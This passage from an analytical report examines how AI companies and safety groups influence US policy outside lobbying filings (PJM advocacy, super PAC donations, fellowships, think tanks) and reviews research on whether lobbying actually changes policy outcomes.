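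PJM is not a government body, so its staff are not covered officials, and arguing for a rule in its meetings is not a lobbying contact. The consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former FERC chairman, represents the Data Center Coalition at PJM, and the coalition's members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Two other former FERC commissioners, Allison Clements and Neil Chatterjee, have roles at firms connected to the data center industry.

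The Coalition also hired registered lobbyists, who contacted the White House about data centers in 2025. A search of lobbying filings would find the organisation but miss its work in PJM's process. The best sources for that work are PJM's published meeting materials and FERC's public dockets. They also show the other side's advocacy, because state consumer advocates and environmental groups take part in PJM's process too.

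### Political money

The largest sums outside the lobbying filings go to political groups. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in such gifts, including money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The money went to super PACs, which can raise unlimited amounts but must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and to nonprofits that do not have to disclose their donors. None of it is reportable on an LD-2, and the twice-yearly contribution reports do not cover gifts to super PACs.

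Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

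Leading the Future passes money to one committee that works on Democratic races and another that works on Republican ones, so adding up the receipts of all three would count the transfers twice. Adding a lobbying firm's income to its client's expenses causes the same problem in lobbying reports. Citation Needed, which runs a tracker of technology money in politics, warns that transfers within such networks can also hide where the money came from.

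A group's announced fundraising total can be much higher than the amount in a single committee's filings. In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The committee itself had raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of about $75 million. The other $65 million or more may have gone to affiliates, or been promised but not yet paid.

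Gifts also differ from spending. By the count Stan cites, AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, less than half of the $180 million in gifts. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank after the election. The $79 million excludes state races and issue advertising by nonprofits. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Campaign Legal Center is right to describe the $180 million as political money, but some of it may never have paid for campaigning.

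Even so, these gifts are far larger than the lobbying budgets. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action and reported spending $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would need about five years to spend as much on lobbying.

Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia also gave $1 million each to President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025). These gifts do appear in a federal lobbying filing, because registrants must list donations to inaugural committees on their contribution reports, but counts of AI lobbying do not use those reports.

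State campaigns have separate records. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a political committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state offices in Texas, where Meta owns data centers. An analyst would look for that spending in the reports committees file with the state. States also keep their own lobbying registers, such as the one in Virginia that lists Steinhauser's group.

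Issue advertising is the hardest of these to follow. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Advertisements that promote a policy without supporting a candidate usually do not appear in FEC reports. A nonprofit's annual tax return shows its total spending, but the public version does not name its donors. With an extension, the return can appear more than ten months after the end of the year.

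The people who run these groups often know Congress well. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Leading the Future's two leaders are Zac Moffatt, who co-founded a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, who once worked for Senator Schumer. A registered lobbyist might have to disclose past work like Vlasto's on a lobbying form, but someone who only runs election campaigns does not.

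### Fellowships and think tanks

Groups concerned about severe AI risks have put much of their money into expertise inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One of its main funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large backer of AI safety work. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Congress.

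Fellowships leave no lobbying filing because a fellow in Congress counts as an official whom others lobby. The Clerk's definition of a covered official in Congress includes anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member or committee. A fellow in a Senate office can therefore advise the senator on an AI bill without making a lobbying contact, although a company that calls the fellow about the same bill is making one.

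Industry has funded fellows too. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had supported a group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Fellows work for the congressional office and may disagree with their funder, so not every fellow should be counted as an advocate. But funders choose which programmes to support, and that choice probably has some effect on the advice offices receive.

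No one has to file a lobbying report when a think tank publishes proposals for AI rules and officials read them, as long as the research was not meant for use in lobbying contacts. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank, had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biological risks, and that its staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

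Grants of this kind are fairly easy to find. Open Philanthropy lists its grants online, and American charities' tax returns list the organisations they fund. These records show who paid whom and how much, but seldom whether the research reached an official or changed anything.

### What experts thought mattered

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how industry influences US policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence, asked which mattered most in AI policy, and invited additions to the list.

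| Channel | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which issues policymakers consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy (taking part directly in policymaking) | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status (policymakers' regard for industry figures) | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Lobbying filings mainly cover advocacy, and they cover only part of it because testimony and public comments are exempt. Setting the agenda may involve lobbying contacts, but it can also happen through a conference speech or a published forecast. If the experts were right, the filings show a rather narrow part of what companies do to influence policy.

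The numbers are counts of interviews and don't measure how strong each channel is, and the prepared list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues interviewed no one who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. Many of the experts were worried about industry's influence, but most did not think that industry had already captured US policy, meaning bent it against the public interest. The interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future was founded, so experts might put more weight on political donations today.

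A newer study supports the emphasis on ideas and framing. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025 for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. But the articles covered the EU's AI Act and three international summits, not Congress. News stories are also more likely to report public arguments than private meetings, which biases the method towards finding influence through narratives.

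### Which side the omission favours

Leaving out unreported advocacy can make the ratio between two sides' spending look too large and the dollar gap look too small. Suppose the filings show $10 million for companies that oppose a rule and $1 million for groups that support it, a ratio of 10 to 1 and a gap of $9 million. If the two sides also spend $40 million and $8 million on work that the filings miss, their totals are $50 million and $9 million, so the ratio is actually about 5.6 to 1 and the gap is $41 million.

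| | Opponents | Supporters | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the filings | $10 million | $1 million | 10 to 1 | $9 million |
| Outside the filings | $40 million | $8 million | 5 to 1 | $32 million |
| Total | $50 million | $9 million | 5.6 to 1 | $41 million |

The filings would overstate the ratio of the opponents' spending to the supporters' and greatly understate the gap in dollars. The supporters' unreported spending only has to be more than a tenth of the opponents' for the true ratio to be lower than the reported one.

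The balance of political donations depends on how Anthropic's $40 million is classified. If it counts as support for regulation, the rest of the industry's donations outweigh it by about 3.5 to 1, assuming Campaign Legal Center's total includes the whole gift. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic with the rest of the industry, and because its total does not cover other donors who support regulation, that classification leaves no pro-regulation donations to compare.

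National totals can also hide what happened in a single contest. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing him. The side that wanted more regulation outspent the other by almost two to one. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries.

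Staff counts give some evidence that the filings miss more of the safety groups' work, relative to their size. Green-Lowe estimated that the equivalent of about 258 full-time advocates and researchers seemed to support active AI governance in 2025, while the two safety groups that Transformer examined in early 2024 had ten registered lobbyists between them. The comparison is loose because most of the 258 were researchers, many of the 258 may never have tried to influence an official, and other groups had lobbyists too.

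Companies have their own unregistered staff, including executives, policy researchers and communications teams, and they can hire former officials as advisers. d'Este and colleagues found that unregistered former congressional officials were concentrated in the largest and most active lobbying firms. Businesses account for most reported AI lobbying. A company may also be able to get its chief executive a meeting with the president, which would not show up in any headcount.

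Neither study of influence channels can settle the matter, because both cover influence by industry but not by foundations or advocacy groups. No one has published a count of AI companies' policy staff to compare with Green-Lowe's count. An analyst could make one from the same sources, company websites and LinkedIn profiles, by listing everyone in a policy, government relations or communications job and checking each name against the lobbying register. The count would miss outside advisers and the share of time each person spent on AI, but it would provide a figure for both sides based on the same definition.

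## From recorded activity to influence

Suppose every filing were complete, so that an analyst knew each client's position and every hour anyone spent trying to sway a federal official. It would still take an argument to get from that activity to influence, and critics of the AI industry usually leave the argument implicit. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies that oppose AI regulation lobby more than the groups that support it.
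2. Lobbying changes what the government does.
3. The side that lobbies more changes it more.
4. Therefore, companies that oppose AI regulation have more influence over AI policy than the groups that support it.

Complete filings would show whether premise 1 holds for each bill, but not whether premises 2 and 3 do, because those are about cause and effect. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the lobbying, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing issues, bills or legislators that attracted different amounts of lobbying.

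### Why the comparison is difficult

Clients tend to lobby hardest when a policy threatens them. Suppose an AI company spends $500,000 in an ordinary quarter and $2 million in a quarter when a strict bill is moving through Congress, but its lobbying has no effect. An analyst comparing quarters would find that strict bills do better when the company lobbies more, and might conclude that lobbying backfires. If the company instead spent most when it expected to win, the same ineffective lobbying would appear to work.

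An industry can also influence policy without any lobbying activity. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), a theoretical paper on why legislators hand decisions to agencies, describes conditions in which "the mere threat of mobilization bends agencies toward industry". If an agency drops a draft rule because it expects industry opposition, the industry gets what it wanted and there is no contact to report.

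Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because a bill can fail in committee, in either chamber or by presidential veto. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, which applies research on lobbying to AI, cites Mahoney's finding that 81 percent of US advocates defending existing policy reported at least some success, compared with 41 percent of those seeking change. Mahoney also found that advocates fully reached their goals 60 percent of the time on niche issues but only 7 percent of the time on issues that affected the whole system. Both findings rely on advocates' own accounts, which tend to overstate success.

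A bill can fail even when nobody lobbies against it. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on telephone bills. Telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups backed the campaign, and no organised group opposed it. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, the session ran out, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that made the tax cut affordable had gone. Someone who knew only that the bill failed might have wrongly inferred that a powerful opponent had blocked it.

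In AI policy, which side has the advantage of defending existing law depends on the issue. Companies that oppose federal audits only have to stop a bill. But when companies want Congress to override state AI laws, they need a bill to pass, and the unions and safety groups that oppose them can win by blocking it.

Lobbyists also spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by comparing lobbying to a matching grant. Legislators care about more issues than they and their staff have time for. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence on one of those issues lets them do more on it with the same time and staff. The help is wasted on a legislator who doesn't want to do the work, so lobbyists go to their allies.

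On this theory, lobbying can change policy without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a senator votes against AI audits after fifty meetings with industry lobbyists but would have voted that way anyway. The meetings may still have mattered, because a senator can do more with a ready-made amendment and a list of undecided colleagues. A study of votes would miss that effect, and a count of contacts would not distinguish these meetings from fifty meetings with an undecided senator.

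### Does the better-funded side win?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study of whether money determines who wins, found that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. The study followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington for four years, using more than 300 interviews and data on over 1,200 organisations.

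The table shows how often the side with more of a given resource got the outcome it wanted. None of the results is statistically significant.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders or department officials as allies | 55 | 56% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
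| Party leaders or the White House as allies | 31 | 45% |

One reason is that opposing sides tended to have similar resources, and most sides included both rich and poor groups. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug companies' association PhRMA was far larger than the activist group ACT UP, which had no lobbyists. But ACT UP had many allies and PhRMA had few, so the gap between the sides was far smaller than the gap between the two organisations. Comparing Meta with a single AI safety group can mislead in the same way, because the more than 130 groups that signed the 2026 letter against federal preemption are all on the safety group's side of that issue.

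Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Sides seeking change had the advantage on 12 of these, and policy changed on five of the 12, or 42 percent, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. Sides defending existing policy had the advantage on the other seven and kept the policy on six. A large advantage therefore seems to have helped defenders but done little for sides seeking change. The evidence that it helped defenders rests on only seven cases, though, and they would have won at least six of them about 15 percent of the time even if the advantage had no effect.

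Another well-known study points the other way. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared policy outcomes with opinion polls on 1,779 policy questions. According to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), they found that the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the 10 industries that lobbied most predicted policy much better than public opinion did.

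Both findings can be true. Gilens and Page asked whether policy matches the preferences of powerful groups, while Baumgartner and colleagues asked whether the richer side wins a particular dispute. Existing policy reflects decades of lobbying, so wealthy groups could lose half of their current disputes and still live under laws that suit them. They may also do well on issues that are never openly contested. A group's support may also predict an outcome without causing it, because the group may support what Congress was going to do anyway.

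### Small effects and large returns

Lobbying that barely changes a bill's chances can still be a good investment. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) examines 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, 45 of which became law. Kang took spending from LDA reports and grouped the main companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. On average, their lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. Competing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effect. A coalition lobbying alone would have to spend $3 million or more to change a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points.

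But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition. Raising the chance of gaining $500 million by 1.2 percentage points is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million spent. Kang's estimate of the average return, which accounts for how rivals would respond, is 137 to 152 percent. If the policy were worth $250 million, the coalition would only break even, and if it were worth $50 million, the coalition would expect to lose $2.4 million.

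The same arithmetic applies to an AI company facing a rule that would cost it $1 billion. Spending $2 million against the rule makes sense if it lowers the rule's chances by more than 0.2 percentage points. Heavy spending is therefore good evidence that a company has a lot at stake, but it may have almost no effect on the result. Safety groups don't earn profits from the rules they support, so they may spend less than companies even where their lobbying would work just as well.

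Filings don't divide spending among policies, so Kang infers the division by assuming that each coalition spends until another dollar of lobbying would bring in only one more dollar of expected benefit. This is a strong assumption, and the estimates will be wrong if companies misjudge what lobbying achieves. The study measures only whether a policy passed. In a shorter article, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang leaves the effect on the content of legislation to future research, and adds that activities such as grassroots mobilisation might keep some policies off the agenda.

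Lobbying seems to have mattered much more in the fight over the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) combined lobbying records with forecasts of how the bill would affect the value of listed companies, and calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent.

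The effect was about 260 times Kang's average, but spending was also very high, at about $54 million for each point of net change, compared with $2.5 million in Kang's example of a coalition lobbying unopposed. EPIC, the university's energy policy institute, notes that companies expecting to gain from the bill outspent those expecting to lose but had less effect. Premise 3 was therefore false in this case.

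A newer study, Serlin and You's *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (2025), looks at individual votes. LDA reports don't name the legislators each group lobbied, so Serlin and You inferred them from the campaign contributions of the group's lobbyists. They found that groups mostly lobbied legislators whose districts leaned the groups' way, as Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts. Legislators faced lobbying from both sides on only 2 percent of votes. This fits the evidence that opponents match each other's resources, because each side can work mainly with its own allies.

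The effects on votes were small. On healthcare, a 10 percent increase in the number of groups lobbying a legislator for a bill raised the chance of a vote in favour by 0.2 percentage points. In Serlin and You's model, doubling the number would raise it by about 1.3 points, or roughly one extra vote if the number doubled for all 100 senators. The estimate for the environment was half as large, and the one for immigration was not clearly different from zero. But most bills die before any vote, and lobbying may matter more at that earlier stage. In Kang's sample, 72 percent of the policies never reached the floor of either chamber.

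Premise 2 therefore has reasonable support, although the measured effects are usually small. Premise 3 is unreliable as a general rule and probably holds best for a side that wants to keep existing policy.

### Did lobbying throttle federal regulation?

Public Citizen claims that the surge in AI lobbyists "effectively throttled" federal regulation. This is the more favourable case, since opponents of federal rules were defending existing policy. In the 98-issue study, a side defending existing policy had a 76 percent chance of keeping it for two years if it had fewer resources than its opponents, and a 94 percent chance if it had more.

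Some lawmakers also changed their tone after the industry lobbied them. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. *Politico* reported a year later that Lieu, by then a co-chair of the House AI task force, was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. The other co-chair, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, and said more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced AI was so dangerous. *Politico* attributed the shift to a campaign led by IBM and Meta.

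This is better evidence than a count of lobbyists, because it identifies people who changed their position and a campaign that tried to change it. But Lieu said he changed his position because nobody had specified the harm a law should prevent. Obernolte later released the 2026 draft bill that would require audits of frontier developers, so any effect of the campaign was limited or temporary.

Congress may have passed no major AI law between 2023 and early 2026 for several other reasons. The simplest is that it passes few laws about anything. Kang notes that only 4.1 percent of the bills and joint resolutions introduced in 2007 and 2008 were enacted. In the 98-issue study, existing policy remained in place for four years on 59 percent of issues. Three years without a major AI law would therefore not have been surprising even if the number of lobbyists had stayed the same.

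Party conflict made a law harder to pass. In 2023 and 2024 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, so any bill needed support from both. In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, but President Trump opposed strict rules. Tanglis and O'Grady themselves say that the White House's only action on AI has been deregulatory. In the 98-issue study, a policy had a 24 percent chance of changing within two years if the administration wasn't defending it and a 6 percent chance if it was. But presidential opposition can't explain the lack of a law in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden favoured more oversight.

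Supporters of regulation also disagreed about what to enact. The 2026 draft bill combined audits with preemption of state laws, so people who wanted audits often rejected the bill because of preemption. Such disagreement among supporters can stop a bill even if its opponents do nothing.

Climate policy offers a parallel. Lobbying raised the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of failing by 13 percentage points, from 45 to 58 percent, which leaves plenty of room for other causes. In *Learning from past climate policy failures*, Meng lists other explanations for the bill's defeat, including President Obama's decision to put health care first and the rise of the conservative Tea Party movement. If lobbying never saved the bill in circumstances where it would otherwise have failed, the chance that the defeated bill would have passed without lobbying is 13 divided by 58, or about 22 percent.

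The same calculation for the defenders in the 98-issue study gives 18 divided by 94, or about 19 percent. If AI regulation resembled these cases, the chance that stronger lobbying explains why Congress didn't act would be roughly one in five. The true figure could be much higher if Congress was otherwise likely to pass a law, and close to zero if it wasn't. Lobbying may have helped to prevent federal regulation, but Tanglis and O'Grady's counts cannot support the near certainty implied by "effectively throttled."

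### Four outcomes since July 2025

Companies have also lost some major fights over AI policy. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. OpenAI had asked for federal preemption that March, and more people reported lobbying on AI in 2025 than in any earlier year. In Serlin and You's model for healthcare, having ten times as many groups lobby every senator on one side would change only about four votes, so a margin of 98 was far more than lobbying could be expected to overcome.

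The vote probably understates support for the moratorium, since nearly every senator who had supported it must have voted to remove it once it was going to lose. Lobbying may also have helped get it into the bill. Filings for April to June can show which clients named the moratorium and how many lobbyists they had, but not who wanted it or who drafted it. The filings weren't due until almost three weeks after the vote.

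An analyst who stopped at that vote would miss preemption's return. On 11 December 2025, after Senator Ted Cruz had failed to get a similar provision through Congress, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Kang recommends following a policy from bill to bill, and gives the example of a solar tax credit that failed in an energy bill and then passed as part of the 2008 bank bailout.

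The order gave supporters of preemption only part of what they wanted, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Illinois House passed its AI audit bill the following May. Filings for the last quarter of 2025 can identify clients that lobbied on preemption and listed the White House as a contact. But Trump already opposed state rules, so a lobbyist who helped draft the order might have affected its wording or timing without being the reason Trump issued it.

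The export controls of June 2026 fit less well with the idea that more lobbying brings more influence. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Axios, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. It also outspent OpenAI, but the Commerce Department still imposed the controls on it. The government delayed OpenAI's latest model in the same quarter that OpenAI set its own record for lobbying spending.

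The lobbying may still have had some effect, because the terms might have been worse without it. Anthropic's filing shows that its lobbyists contacted the Commerce Department and worked on export controls, but each entry covers the whole quarter. Contacts in April could have been a failed attempt to prevent the controls, and contacts in late June an attempt to get them lifted, but both would look the same on the form. The controls could also have contributed to the quarter's higher spending.

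In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well. The AI super PACs' biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina. These results are further evidence that money doesn't guarantee success, but weak evidence about lobbying, which is a different activity. Transformer also thought that AI decided few votes outside some local races, so many of the industry's candidates may have lost for other reasons.

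If companies lobby more when they feel threatened, the industry's election loss should lead them to spend more in 2027, as the new Congress takes up AI bills. Lobbying filings would show the increase, but it would not be evidence that the industry had become more powerful.

### Evidence that could show cause

Comparing the text of bills with lobbyists' drafts can show where a provision came from. The political scientist Amy McKay used plagiarism-detection software to compare lobbyists' language with health reform legislation from 2009, according to a review published by the Independent Institute. The website LobbyPlag did something similar for the European Union's data protection law. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) reports that one member of the European Parliament proposed over 150 amendments to weaken the law, many of them copied from lobbyists.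 He later said he hadn't known that his assistant had submitted them.

Copied text doesn't always change the law. The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* says that most of the amendment phrases McKay linked to special-interest money never reached the bill. A legislator who already agreed with the lobbyist might have written something similar without help. The case for influence is stronger if the lobbyist's draft came first, the wording is distinctive, and an earlier version of the bill took a different approach. Researchers could compare Anthropic's leaked AI bill in this way with whatever text senators eventually introduce.

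Meeting records add information about access. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) used language models to match lobby groups' position papers to members' speeches and amendments. They checked the matches against retweets and public records of meetings. Their best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that a match shows similar views but doesn't prove influence. The meetings took place in the parliamentary term after the speeches and amendments, so the meetings could not have caused them.

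McKay's *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for members of the Senate committee working on health reform were four times as likely as other lobbyists to have their requests introduced as amendments. Part of the difference could arise because lobbyists raise money for senators who already agree with them. A better test would compare a legislator's amendments before and after a meeting with a lobbyist, and check whether similar legislators who had no meeting changed theirs too. US filings don't name the legislators or date the meetings, but Canada's monthly reports do both, so an analyst could try this test on the amendments to Canada's AI bill.

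Sudden changes in access can help separate the effect of lobbying from the reasons people lobby. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used senators' departures to estimate what connections were worth to lobbyists. Kim (2019) used politicians' moves between congressional committees, which change the value of a company's connections for reasons the company doesn't control.

A change of this sort will come in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and every committee gets a new chair. Some AI companies already employ lobbyists who used to work for the incoming chairs, and others employ lobbyists who used to work for the outgoing ones. An analyst could list what each company requests in public letters and comments, then count how many of those requests appear in committee drafts before and after January. The new majority may favour different policies regardless of who lobbies it, so the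 analyst would have to compare companies that ask for similar things. If companies with ties to the new chairs began to get more of their requests, and those with ties to the old chairs fewer, access would be the most likely reason.
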